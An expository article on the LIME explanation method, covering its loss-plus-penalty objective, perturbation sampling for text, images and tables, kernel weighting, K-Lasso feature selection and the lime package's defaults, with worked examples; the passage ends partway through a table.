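# LIME: local surrogate explanations, the loss-plus-penalty objective as Bayesian model selection, and the problem of stability

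## What LIME does and the ideas it rests on

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains individual predictions of machine-learning models. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin of the University of Washington introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Given an input and the model's output, LIME lists a few readable parts of the input, such as words or symptoms, each with a number that gives the strength and direction of its influence on the output. To get these numbers, LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the outputs.

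LIME's fit balances closeness to the original model against simplicity. This trade-off has the same mathematical form as a standard calculation in Bayesian statistics, so LIME can be read as selecting the most probable simple explanation. But LIME alters copies of the input at random, so two runs on the same prediction can give different lists of features.

### Deciding whether to trust a prediction

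LIME is meant for someone who has a model's prediction but cannot interpret the model itself. The model, which may be a neural network or a vote among a thousand decision trees, is a black box, meaning that the user can only send it inputs and see its outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between deciding whether to act on a particular prediction, as a doctor must with a suggested diagnosis, and deciding whether to put the model into use at all.

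The usual evidence for the second decision is accuracy on examples held back from training. Ribeiro and colleagues think this evidence is weaker than it looks. One reason is that data can leak. In a case they cite from earlier work, patient identification numbers correlated heavily with the diagnosis in both the training and the validation data, so a model that relied on the numbers would score well in validation and fail on new patients. Data in the field may also differ from data in the laboratory, and the accuracy score may not measure what the system's owner wants.

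"Why Should I Trust You?" gives the example of a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and gets 94% of held-out messages right. LIME's explanation of one prediction included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting", which comes from the message header, appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those messages belonged to the atheism class. The held-out messages came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so the accuracy score did not reveal the problem.

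LIME shows what a prediction depends on, but a person with some knowledge of the subject has to judge whether that dependence is sensible. The explanation of this classifier was useful because a reader already knows that message headers have nothing to do with religion.

### The procedure

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. LIME would first make copies of the record with some entries removed. One copy might lack the headache, and another both the sneeze and the note that the patient has no fatigue. LIME runs the model on each copy, records the predicted probability of flu, and gives the copy a larger weight the more of the original record it keeps. It then fits a simple model to these weighted results, usually a sum with one coefficient per entry, and the few coefficients that differ from zero are the explanation. In the illustration,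 sneeze and headache count towards flu and "no fatigue" counts against it. The doctor can compare that list with medical knowledge and the patient's history.

The input being explained is called the instance, and its altered copies are called perturbed samples. The simple model is called a surrogate because it stands in for the black box. LIME and many competing methods produce feature attributions, which are explanations that assign a number to each part of the input.

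A feature attribution of this sort yields a prediction that anyone can check. *LIME*, an April 2016 blog post by the method's first author, explains the output of a 500-tree random forest (a model that pools the votes of many decision trees) on the same newsgroup task. The forest gave one message a probability of 0.57 of belonging to the atheism class, and LIME gave the words "Host" and "NNTP" weights of 0.14 and 0.12. If the weights are right, deleting both words should lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and according to the post it did.

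Training a readable model on the outputs of an unreadable one was an old idea by 2016. In their paper that year, Ribeiro and colleagues cite Craven and Shavlik, who extracted decision trees from neural networks in 1996. They also cite Baehrens and colleagues, who in 2010 explained classifiers through the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input. Štrumbelj and Kononenko explained predictions by perturbing inputs the same year. Ribeiro and colleagues object that the earlier surrogates tried to imitate the whole model, and that none of these methods limited how much a person would have to read. LIME approximates the model only near the prediction being explained, and limits the complexity of the explanation as part of the fit.

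### Local, interpretable, model-agnostic

"Model-agnostic" means that LIME uses only the black box's inputs and outputs. The same code can therefore explain a random forest, a neural network or a future type of model, and a user can compare explanations from two competing models side by side. However, LIME's only information about the model is its outputs on the inputs LIME happens to query.

LIME's explanations must be interpretable, which depends on the reader. A linear model has a simple form, but people can't make sense of one with thousands of non-zero coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that the black box's own inputs may be meaningless to people. Many text models use word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that encode a word's typical contexts. For text, LIME's surrogate instead uses the presence or absence of each word, even when the black box does not.

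"Local" means that the surrogate has to match the black box only near the instance. The 2016 paper calls this local fidelity and motivates it with a drawing of a curved, irregular boundary between two classes and a straight line that follows the boundary well near one marked point and badly elsewhere. Similarly, the straight line 2x − 1 approximates the curve x² well near x = 1. At x = 1.1 the line gives 1.20 and the curve gives 1.21, but at x = −3 the line gives −7 and the curve gives 9.

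Text models are nonlinear in the same way. Suppose a classifier returns the probability that a film review is positive, and handles negation properly. For the two-word review "not bad", deleting "bad" leaves only "not" and lowers the probability. A surrogate that relies heavily on the closest copies will therefore give "bad" a positive weight. That weight is correct for this review, but a user who took it as a description of the classifier in general would wrongly expect "bad" to improve the score of "a bad film".

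A locally faithful explanation doesn't support conclusions about other inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues note that features that matter across the whole data may not matter for one instance, and vice versa. An explanation that was faithful everywhere would also be faithful locally, but they consider it an unsolved problem to produce a readable one for a complex model. To help users judge the model as a whole, they propose showing a small set of local explanations, chosen to cover the important features without repetition.

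Local fidelity can also fail when the black box is highly nonlinear even close to the instance, because no short linear explanation will match it there. LIME will still return an explanation, so the 2016 paper suggests measuring how well it matches the black box on the perturbed samples and reporting the result to the user.

### Weighted fits, penalties and posteriors

Least squares finds the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared gaps between a model's outputs and the data. Weighted least squares multiplies each squared gap by a weight, so a gap of a given size adds more to the sum at a heavily weighted point. For example, the model might be a single number and the data 0.9, with weight 1, and 0.3, with weight 0.5. The ordinary fit is the average, 0.6, while the weighted fit is (1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) / 1.5 = 0.7. In LIME, the data are the black box's predictions, and the weights reflect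 each point's closeness to the instance being explained.

A fit that minimises error alone will use every feature, including those that barely help. Statisticians discourage this by minimising the error plus a penalty on complexity. The simplest penalty counts the non-zero coefficients. Ridge regression adds up the squares of the coefficients instead, and the lasso adds up their absolute values. Suppose the error is (2 − w₁)² + (0.3 − w₂)², where w₁ and w₂ are the coefficients of two features, and we add each penalty in turn with weight 1. The coefficients that minimise the total are then:

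| Penalty added to the error | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.3 |
| Number of non-zero coefficients | 2 | 0 |
| Ridge (sum of squares) | 1 | 0.15 |
| Lasso (sum of absolute values) | 1.5 | 0 |

Ridge halves both coefficients. The lasso shrinks the large one and removes the small one. Penalizing the number of nonzero coefficients removes the small one and leaves the large one unchanged. This is arguably what a reader of explanations wants, but with many features, finding the best subset can take a great deal of computation. The original LIME caps the number of features and chooses them with the lasso, which takes less computation.

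Bayesian statistics reaches a similar result by assigning probabilities to the candidate models themselves. A candidate's likelihood is the probability it assigns to the observed data. Its prior is its probability before the data are seen, and its posterior is its probability afterwards, which is proportional to likelihood times prior. Suppose a coin is either fair or biased to land heads 80% of the time, with priors of 0.9 and 0.1, and three tosses give three heads. The likelihoods are 0.125 and 0.512, which favour the biased coin. Multiplied by the priors, they become 0.1125 and 0.0512, so the posterior probability that the coin is fair is about 0.69. The candidate with the highest posterior, here the fair coin, is called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) choice.

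Logarithms turn this product into a sum. With natural logarithms and the signs reversed, the fair coin scores 2.08 for its fit to the data and 0.11 for its prior, for a total of 2.18 (each figure is rounded separately). The biased coin scores 0.67 and 2.30, for a total of 2.97. The fair coin is preferred because its total is lower. Each total combines a penalty for fitting the data badly with a penalty for being implausible before the data were seen. If the prior makes complicated models implausible, the sum closely resembles an error plus a complexity penalty. The Bayesian reading of LIME is based on that resemblance.

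### Where LIME is in use in 2025 and 2026

The clearest counts of LIME's use come from health research. Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in healthcare*, reviewed 36 empirical studies from 2020 to 2025 and found LIME in about 11. SHAP, a 2017 method that divides a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory, appeared in 21. Shiddik (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, reports LIME in 21 of 70 papers, though these include surveys and conceptual pieces as well as applications. LIME's share is much smaller in some areas of health research. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* counts 22 studies with explanation methods, 21 using SHAP and one using LIME.

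The choice between LIME and SHAP can change the explanation a clinician sees. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, applied both methods to one patient's predicted risk of heart disease. Both gave the slope of a segment of the patient's heart trace a large positive contribution (0.19 under LIME, 0.14 under SHAP). Under LIME, the largest negative factor was the absence of chest pain during exercise, at −0.13, while the type of chest pain contributed only −0.02. Under SHAP, the type of chest pain was the largest negative factor, at −0.15. The two methods define a contribution differently, so this difference does not necessarily mean that either calculation is wrong.

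Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers who work with language models and text classifiers. Seven had used LIME and eight SHAP, and 11 of the 15 found their explanation methods insufficient for their purposes. In financial supervision, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, report international guidance under which insurers' use of complex AI could be conditional on using tools such as LIME or Shapley values (the quantities behind SHAP) and recognizing their limits. In computer security, *L-XAIDS* (2025) uses LIME to explain the output of a system that detects network intrusions.

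Researchers have also adapted LIME to large language models. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, extends a method derived from LIME to measure how the words of a prompt affect generated text and edited images. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses LIME as a baseline but perturbs whole sentences, on the grounds that altering single tokens (words or fragments of words) breaks the syntax and gives the model inputs unlike those it normally receives.

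## Turning one input into a set of perturbed samples

LIME fits its surrogate to the black box's outputs on altered copies of the instance. To make these copies, it starts from a list of parts that a reader can recognise, such as the words of a review. A vector of ones and zeros, which Ribeiro and colleagues call the interpretable representation, records which parts are present. The instance's vector is all ones, while a perturbed sample's vector, or mask, usually has some zeros. LIME turns each mask back into a text, image or record before querying the black box.

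The surrogate's only inputs are the masks. If two samples differ in a way the masks don't record, the explanation cannot show that difference. The choice of what the masks record therefore determines much of what LIME can report, before the surrogate is fitted.

### Text: deleting words

For text, the parts are the distinct words. Under the 2016 paper's rule, LIME picks how many parts to keep, with every number equally likely, then keeps that many at random and removes the rest. The current software, as described in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021), instead picks how many distinct words to delete, from one to all of them, and deletes a random set of that size. Both rules produce much the same mix of copies.

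The Python package by the method's authors, lime, uses 5,000 samples by default, and the first is the unaltered instance. For the review "not bad", the random draws divide as follows:

| Mask (not, bad) | Text sent to the black box | Share of random draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | "not bad" | none (only the unaltered instance) |
| 1, 0 | "not" | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | "bad" | 1/4 |
| 0, 0 | empty text | 1/2 |

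About half of the queries are therefore empty texts. The problem shrinks as texts get longer. With 20 distinct words, one copy in 20 is empty and one in 20 is missing exactly one word.

By default, the software deletes every occurrence of a word at once, so if "good" appears ten times, it removes all ten. An alternative setting treats each occurrence separately and replaces deleted words with a made-up filler word. The documentation recommends this setting only for classifiers that use word order. A classifier that handles negation uses word order, but this setting can give it samples in which a nonsense word follows "not", which are unlike normal reviews.

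Deleting a part is also only one way to make it "absent". Suppose LIME replaced "bad" with "good". The black box would receive "not good", the probability of a positive review would drop, and "bad" would get a positive weight. If LIME replaced it with "terrible", the probability would probably barely change, and the weight of "bad" would be near zero. A weight measures the effect of a part relative to whatever replaces it, which is easy to forget when looking only at the list of weights.

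Words that aren't in the text never appear in the explanation. If a spam filter passes a message because it lacks the word "free", deleting words from the message can't reveal that.

### Images: hiding patches

For images, LIME uses superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, because single pixels mean nothing to a reader. The default algorithm, quickshift, groups pixels by colour and position. In the 2016 paper, a zero in the mask means a greyed-out patch. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) reports that the software instead fills the patch with its average colour, unless the user supplies another colour. Black and blurred patches are also common choices, according to *GLIME* (2023).

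When LIME "removes" a patch of an image by replacing it with its average colour, a patch of clear sky looks almost the same as before, so the black box's output barely changes. Garreau and Mardaoui note that such a patch can get a weight near zero even when it is important for the prediction.

The software also draws image masks differently from the paper. It keeps or hides each patch with equal probability, so the default image explanation is based almost entirely on copies with about half their patches hidden. With 100 patches, about 96% of copies keep between 40 and 60, and practically none lose ten or fewer. If every number of kept patches were equally likely, as the paper's rule suggests, about one copy in ten would lose ten or fewer.

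Some model behaviours cannot be explained in terms of patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", where the tone covers the whole picture. Greying out patches would remove a little sepia each time, so each patch would get a small weight. Filling patches with their average colour would leave the copies as sepia as before, so the weights would all be close to zero. A user could not learn from either result that the model responds to tone.

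Even where the patches suit the behaviour, their boundaries matter. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to classify scanned documents and explained its predictions on invoices, budgets and forms. They compared two superpixel algorithms, quickshift and SLIC, with regions drawn around blocks of text. R², the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, was 0.39 with quickshift, 0.22 with SLIC and 0.56 with text blocks. They also restored the regions of a masked page in order of importance and scored how early the classifier's confidence rose. Quickshift scored 0.08, SLIC 0.37 and text blocks 0.76. The text-block explanations showed that the classifier relied on identification codes printed on the documents, which the superpixels often obscured.

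Telnoff and colleagues attribute these gains to regions that match a document's structure. That is probably only part of the reason, since having few regions seems to help a linear surrogate about as much as having meaningful ones. A four-by-four grid, which ignores the text, reached an R² of 0.51 and scored 0.59 on the restoration test, ahead of both superpixel algorithms. Adding a fine grid to the text blocks lowered R² to between 0.24 and 0.29.

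### Tables: cutting numbers into bins

Most models need a value in every column, so LIME cannot delete a person's age from a record. The tabular version included with the software instead divides each numerical column into bins. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) describe how it works.

Suppose a loan applicant is 27 and the quartiles of age in the training data are 28, 37 and 48. The quartiles divide the ages into four bins, each with a quarter of the records, and the applicant is in the lowest. For each sample, LIME picks one of the four bins with equal probability, say 37 to 48. The black box needs an actual age, so LIME draws one from a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve cut off at the edges of the bin, whose centre and spread come from the training data. If the draw gives 41, the black box receives a record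 with age 41, and the mask gets a zero because 41 is outside the applicant's bin. If LIME had picked the lowest bin, the mask would have got a one for any age drawn.

LIME repeats this for every numerical column. For categorical columns, such as occupation, it draws a value with probability equal to its frequency in the training data, and enters a one if the drawn value matches the instance's value.

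A feature now counts as "present" when the sample's value falls in the same bin as the applicant's. For this applicant, a sample aged 19 counts as having the same age and a sample aged 29 does not. If the black box gives very different outputs for people aged 19 and 27, the explanation cannot show it. Two applicants whose values all fall in the same bins will get the same explanation, apart from random variation and the one query made on each applicant's unaltered record. The position of the bin edges also affects the size of the weights.

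These samples are not concentrated around the instance. Each numerical feature stays in the instance's bin in only a quarter of them, so with ten such features, the average sample keeps two or three in the same bins as the instance. The explanation is local only because LIME later weights the samples. Users can turn binning off, and the software then draws values from a normal distribution centred on either the instance or the column's mean.

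### Samples unlike any real input

The tabular sampler draws each column independently, so it ignores correlations in the training data. Suppose for simplicity that the radius and perimeter of cell nuclei in breast-cancer records rank the patients in exactly the same order. With four bins each, there are 16 combinations, but real patients fall into only four. LIME draws all 16 equally often, so three quarters of its samples would describe nuclei whose radius and perimeter don't match.

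In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) distinguishes merely unlikely inputs from impossible ones. He generated samples around 250 US census records by adding random noise to five numerical columns. Age, capital gains and capital losses cannot be negative, and weekly working hours must lie between 0 and 168. With independent noise, 72.86% of the samples broke at least one of these constraints, compared with 73.20% when the noise preserved the correlations between the columns.

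Most people have no capital gains and no capital losses, and symmetric noise around zero is negative half the time. If the noise is independent, the chance that at least one of the two columns turns negative is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. Preserving the correlations doesn't prevent these negative values. LIME's default bins avoid them by keeping each value within the range of the training data, but still allow combinations of values that don't occur.

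Text has the same problem. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that deletion can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad". There is little reason to trust a classifier trained on ordinary sentences when its input is such a fragment, yet LIME uses the classifier's output in the fit. Because so many of LIME's queries are unlike real inputs, someone can also build a model whose LIME explanations are misleading. Garreau and Mardaoui describe this vulnerability as well known.

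Garreau and von Luxburg argue that the samples don't need to look real. The samples' purpose is to explore the black box's values around the instance, and they consider a normal distribution that roughly imitates the data good enough for that. This is reasonable if the user wants to know how the black box behaves, including under hypothetical changes to one feature, but less convincing if the user wants to know what drives decisions about real applicants, since most of the samples may be unlike any record the black box will receive.

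Two samplers can give different explanations that look about equally faithful, so the surrogate's accuracy may not be enough to choose between them. When Burger changed the sampling procedure for a random forest trained on the census data, the surrogate's coefficients changed, but its disagreement with the forest on held-out points did not change as much.

### Making the samples more realistic

The *LIME* page in the documentation for ELI5, a separate Python library, calls generating fake data "the main issue". For non-text data, ELI5 offers kernel density estimation, which draws new points close to existing records so that they resemble the original data.

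In *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, Cinquini and Guidotti (2022) model the dependencies between features. They imagine a bank that refuses a loan to a 24-year-old with a high-school education. LIME might attribute the refusal to the education level, using samples that include a 24-year-old with a doctorate. Their method, CALIME, first estimates from a reference dataset which features depend on which others. To make a sample, it draws new values for some of the features that depend on nothing else. It then recomputes the dependent features with regression models, so if education depends on age, it changes only when age changes.

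Cinquini and Guidotti measured realism by the average distance from a sample to the nearest real record, and the surrogate's fit by R²:

| Dataset | Distance, LIME | Distance, CALIME | R², LIME | R², CALIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 0.188 | 0.085 | 0.657 | 0.661 |
| Red wine | 0.234 | 0.092 | 0.489 | 0.683 |
| Image segments | 0.608 | 0.487 | 0.398 | 0.453 |
| Breast cancer | 0.340 | 0.298 | 0.650 | 0.726 |

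CALIME's samples are closer to real records than LIME's in all four datasets, and less than half as far away in two. The R² figures are weaker evidence, because each method fits and scores its surrogate on its own samples. A high score could mean that the samples are easier to fit, as the ELI5 documentation also warns. CALIME generally scored higher, but for a neural network on the breast-cancer data with all 30 features, LIME scored 0.44 and CALIME 0.41.

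CALIME takes about ten times as long as LIME and handles only continuous features. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) adds that a suitable reference dataset may not be available. Tabular LIME also needs training data, but only as summary statistics for each column. When CALIME makes age and education vary together, it is harder to separate their effects with a linear surrogate. An unrealistic sample, such as the 24-year-old with a doctorate, is useful because it changes one feature at a time.

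Mihaila and colleagues try to get both realism and separation for text. They object to an earlier method in which a language model freely paraphrases the sentence, because paraphrasing changes vocabulary, syntax and tone at once. In LIME-LLM, words with a one in the mask stay unchanged, and the language model fills only the gaps. Half of the fills are meant to keep the classifier's label and half to change it. The language model's associations between words and labels therefore influence the samples, which is a drawback when explaining a different classifier.

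They compared the resulting explanations with words that human annotators had marked as important in 150 texts. Their main score, ROC-AUC, is the probability that an explanation ranks a marked word above an unmarked one, so random ranking gives 0.5. LIME-LLM scored 34% higher than LIME on film reviews, 87% higher on hateful posts and 135% higher on ungrammatical sentences. The last figure is less impressive than it sounds because LIME-LLM scored only 0.598 there, which implies about 0.25 for LIME, far worse than chance. Agreement with annotators also doesn't show that the classifier relied on those words.

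For images, *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) replaced LIME's grey patches with synthesised content, because the greyed-out pictures were unrealistic. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) does the same with a newer inpainting model, a network that fills holes in pictures. Its samples were closer to the original data than those of LIME or the 2019 method, but took more computation than LIME's. Good inpainting can also restore the feature it was meant to remove. If the model redraws a dog's hidden ear from the rest of the head, the classifier's output may hardly change, and the ear will then get little weight even if the classifier depends on it heavily.

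## The weighted loss, the complexity penalty and the fitting procedure

Once LIME has queried the black box on the perturbed samples, it has a list of masks with an output for each, and it must choose one surrogate to summarise them. Ribeiro and colleagues write the choice as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

where "argmin" means the g that makes the sum in brackets as small as possible.

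| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The instance |
| f | The black-box model; for a classifier, f(x) is the probability of one class |
| G | The family of allowed surrogates, such as linear models, decision trees or rule lists |
| g | One surrogate from that family, which takes a mask as its input |
| πₓ | The proximity kernel, which gives a sample more weight the closer it is to x |
| L | The loss: how badly g matches f near x |
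| Ω(g) | The complexity of g, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model |
| ξ(x) | The explanation, meaning the surrogate with the smallest total |

With several classes, LIME explains each one separately.

The formula leaves G, L, πₓ and Ω open, and each of them affects the result. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every feature-attribution method relies on assumptions, and they list LIME among the methods that depend on which neighbourhood counts as local. LIME's neighbourhood depends on both the sampling rule and the kernel, so a user can change it without changing the formula. The formula also has no separate constant that sets how much extra error to accept for a simpler surrogate, so any such weighting has to be part of Ω.

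### The loss and the kernel

The 2016 paper works with linear surrogates, whose output is a sum of one weight for each part that is present. Its loss is the weighted sum of squares

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the perturbed samples, where z is the altered text or image and z′ is its mask. The weight comes from an exponential kernel,

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. A sample at distance zero has weight 1, a sample at distance σ has weight 0.37, and at twice that distance the weight is only 0.02.

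Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors) for text and Euclidean distance for images. The Python package lime differs in a few details that matter when comparing settings. It measures distance between masks, at least for text, images and binned tables. It defaults to cosine distance for text and images and to Euclidean distance for tables. It also takes the square root of the kernel above, which gives exp(−D² / 2ν²), so a width of ν in the software corresponds to σ ≈ 1.41ν in the paper's formula.

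For text, Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the weight depends only on the share of distinct words deleted. At the default width, a copy missing 10% of its distinct words gets a weight of 0.98, one missing half gets 0.50, and one missing 90% gets 0.02. Deleting "the" from a review therefore lowers the weight as much as deleting "not", although deleting "not" may reverse the meaning.

The width also affects what the fitted weights measure. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) explains that, in an unpenalised fit, a very small width makes each weight the effect of deleting that part alone, while a very large width makes it the average effect of deleting the part across all combinations of the other parts.

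### Fitting "not bad" by hand

Suppose a classifier gives the review "not bad" a 0.8 probability of being positive. It gives 0.4 to "not" alone, 0.1 to "bad" alone and 0.5 to an empty text. Let the proximity weight halve with each deleted word, as it does under the exponential kernel with Euclidean distance between masks and σ of about 1.20. To keep the arithmetic short, assume each of the four masks occurs once.

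The surrogate is an intercept plus one coefficient for each word present. The 2016 paper's formula has no intercept, but the software fits one. Without an intercept, the surrogate would have to output 0 for the empty text, where the classifier returns 0.5.

With these particular weights, the presence of one word is uncorrelated with the presence of the other. Each coefficient is then simply the weighted average output with the word minus the weighted average output without it:

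- "not": (1 × 0.8 + ½ × 0.4) / 1.5 = 0.667 with the word, and (½ × 0.1 + ¼ × 0.5) / 0.75 = 0.233 without it, so the coefficient is 0.433.
- "bad": (1 × 0.8 + ½ × 0.1) / 1.5 = 0.567 with the word, and (½ × 0.4 + ¼ × 0.5) / 0.75 = 0.433 without it, so the coefficient is 0.133.

The weighted average of all four outputs is 0.522, and each word is present in two thirds of the total weight. The intercept is therefore 0.522 − ⅔ × (0.433 + 0.133) = 0.144. The surrogate compares with the classifier as follows:

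| Text | Classifier | Weight | Surrogate | Gap | Weighted squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | 0.8 | 1 | 0.711 | 0.089 | 0.0079 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 1/2 | 0.578 | −0.178 | 0.0158 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | 1/2 | 0.278 | −0.178 | 0.0158 |
| empty | 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.144 | 0.356 | 0.0316 |

The last column adds up to 0.0711, the smallest weighted error possible with an intercept and two coefficients. A user would see two words marked as positive, with "not" weighted a little over three times as heavily as "bad".

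The surrogate is wrong even on the review it is supposed to explain, where it gives 0.711 and the classifier gives 0.8. The objective doesn't require an exact match there, because the instance is only one point in the sum, although it has the largest weight. The package returns the surrogate's prediction for the instance and the fit's R², so a user can check the fit. Here R², calculated with the proximity weights, is 0.59.

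The remaining error comes from an interaction between the words. "Bad" lowers the probability by 0.4 when it stands alone (from 0.5 to 0.1) and raises it by 0.4 when it follows "not" (from 0.4 to 0.8). With each word coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent, the classifier's four outputs are exactly

0.5 − 0.1 × not − 0.4 × bad + 0.8 × not × bad

An additive surrogate has no product term, so it must give "bad" the same effect with or without "not". For any choice of coefficients, the gap on "not bad" plus the gap on the empty text, minus the other two gaps, equals 0.8. Fitting can only change how the error is distributed among the four texts. Weighted least squares makes the size of each gap inversely proportional to the text's weight, so the gap on the empty text is four times the gap on "not bad", which has four times the weight.

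More samples would not help, since the surrogate already uses every possible mask. Adding the pair "not bad" as a third feature would give a perfect fit, but the surrogate would then have four parameters for four outputs and would only restate the data. Without that feature, the user sees +0.133 for "bad" and is not told that the word's effect reverses when "not" is absent.

### A hard limit on the number of features

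For the penalty, Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω(g) to zero if the surrogate has at most K non-zero weights and to infinity if it has more. Minimising the sum then means finding the best-fitting surrogate with no more than K features. With K = 1, there are three candidates for the "not bad" example:

| Features used | Intercept | Coefficient | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.522 | – | 0.174 |
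| "bad" | 0.433 | 0.133 | 0.165 |
| "not" | 0.233 | 0.433 | 0.0800 |

LIME would choose "not". With K = 2 it would use both words, although the second lowers the error only from 0.0800 to 0.0711.

A hard limit on the number of features is easy to explain to users, but features within the limit carry no penalty. The surrogate will therefore use all K if each improves the fit even slightly. A fixed penalty per feature would exclude those that improve the fit too little to be worth reading. In this example, "not" alone would have the lowest total of loss and penalty at any penalty per feature between 0.009 and 0.094. Below that range both words would be included, and above it neither would.

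Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that K could depend on how much the user can handle, or vary between instances, but leave this to future work. They used K = 10 in their simulated experiments and K = 6 when they asked people to choose between two classifiers.

The hard limit makes the exact problem very slow to solve. A text of 100 distinct words with K = 10 has about 17 trillion possible sets of ten words, and each set needs its own least-squares fit. At a million fits a second, trying them all would take about 200 days. Cleverer searches can skip many of the sets, but the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Ribeiro and colleagues describe solving it directly as intractable.

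### K-Lasso

Their approximation, K-Lasso, chooses the features with the lasso and then throws away the lasso's coefficients. It has two steps:

1. Start with a lasso penalty so large that every coefficient is zero, and lower it gradually. Features enter the model one after another, and the procedure keeps the set it has when it reaches K features.
2. Refit the surrogate on those features alone by weighted least squares, with no lasso penalty.

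The first step takes little computation because efficient algorithms can compute all the lasso solutions, known as the regularisation path, in one pass. LIME's code uses scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.lars_path*, which has no setting for sample weights. The code therefore subtracts the weighted averages from each sample's mask and output, then multiplies both by the square root of the sample's weight, so that squaring the gap restores the full weight.

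In the "not bad" example, the lasso minimises the weighted error plus λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. Because the two words are uncorrelated, each lasso coefficient is just the least-squares coefficient minus λ, or zero once λ is larger:

| λ | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.133 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.283 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.383 | 0.083 |
| 0 | 0.433 | 0.133 |

"Not" enters the model when λ falls below 0.433, and "bad" enters below 0.133. For K = 1, K-Lasso therefore picks "not", the same choice as the exact search. The refit matters because the lasso shrinks the coefficients it keeps. At λ = 0.15, the coefficient for "not" is 0.283 before the refit and 0.433 after it.

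K-Lasso can miss the best set of features when they are correlated. Suppose an output is the sum of two features, and a third feature is correlated with both. The third may enter the lasso path first. If K = 2, that leaves room for only one of the two features in the sum. This is probably less of a problem in LIME than with ordinary data, because LIME's samplers for images and tables switch features on and off independently.

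Most of the running time goes into querying the black box. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a 1,000-tree random forest in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 samples. Explaining a prediction by Google's Inception image network took around ten minutes.

### What the software does instead

By default, lime chooses between two methods other than K-Lasso, depending on the number of features requested. The lasso path is available as an option.

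For six or fewer features, LIME uses forward selection. It first finds the feature that gives the best fit on its own, then the feature that improves the fit most when added to the first, and so on. Choosing six words out of 100 this way takes 585 small regressions, compared with about 1.2 billion for an exhaustive search. But forward selection never removes a feature, so one chosen early stays in the explanation even if later choices make it redundant.

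When more than six features are requested, the software fits a model to all the available features and keeps those with the largest coefficients in absolute value. The default for text and tabular explanations is ten features, so most users get this method if they leave the settings alone. For images the default limit is 100,000 features, far more than the number of patches, so the surrogate normally uses every patch, and a limit applies only when the software displays the result.

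After choosing the features, the software fits the final surrogate by ridge regression. It minimises

Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + λ × (sum of squared coefficients)

with λ = 1 and no penalty on the intercept. The choice of 1 seems to have no deeper reason behind it. It is the default of scikit-learn, the machine-learning library that LIME's code relies on, and another implementation of LIME, Xplique, uses 2.

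The difference usually matters little, because the loss is summed over thousands of samples while the penalty is added only once. With only the four samples of the hand calculation, a penalty of 1 would shrink both coefficients by two thirds, to 0.144 for "not" and 0.044 for "bad". If each of the four masks occurred 1,250 times, for a total of 5,000 samples, the same penalty would shrink the coefficients by less than 0.2%.

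Mardaoui and Garreau use this argument to justify ignoring the penalty in their analysis of text explanations. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* tests the argument by explaining a linear black box 100 times with 5,000 samples. The coefficients looked the same with a penalty of 1 as with none, and only a penalty of 1,000 visibly shrank them towards zero.

The argument fails when the proximity weights are tiny. *GLIME* considers an image with 20 patches and a kernel width of 0.25. Hiding a single patch gives a weight of about one ten-millionth, and hiding half the patches gives about 10⁻⁷⁰. Nearly all the samples then add almost nothing to the loss, so the penalty dominates and pulls the coefficients towards zero. However, this calculation uses Euclidean distance between masks. With the package's default cosine distance, the same width gives a half-hidden image a weight of about 0.50, and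 a penalty of 1 has little effect on the default 1,000 samples. A user who switches the distance without changing the width could run into the problem that *GLIME* describes.

The penalty also matters for "not bad" under the package's default text settings, for a different reason. About half of the 5,000 samples are empty texts, and only one is the full review. With the default proximity weights, the totals are:

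| Text | Copies | Weight per copy | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "not" | 1,250 | 0.50 | 629 |
| "bad" | 1,250 | 0.50 | 629 |
| empty | 2,500 | 0.0003 | 0.8 |

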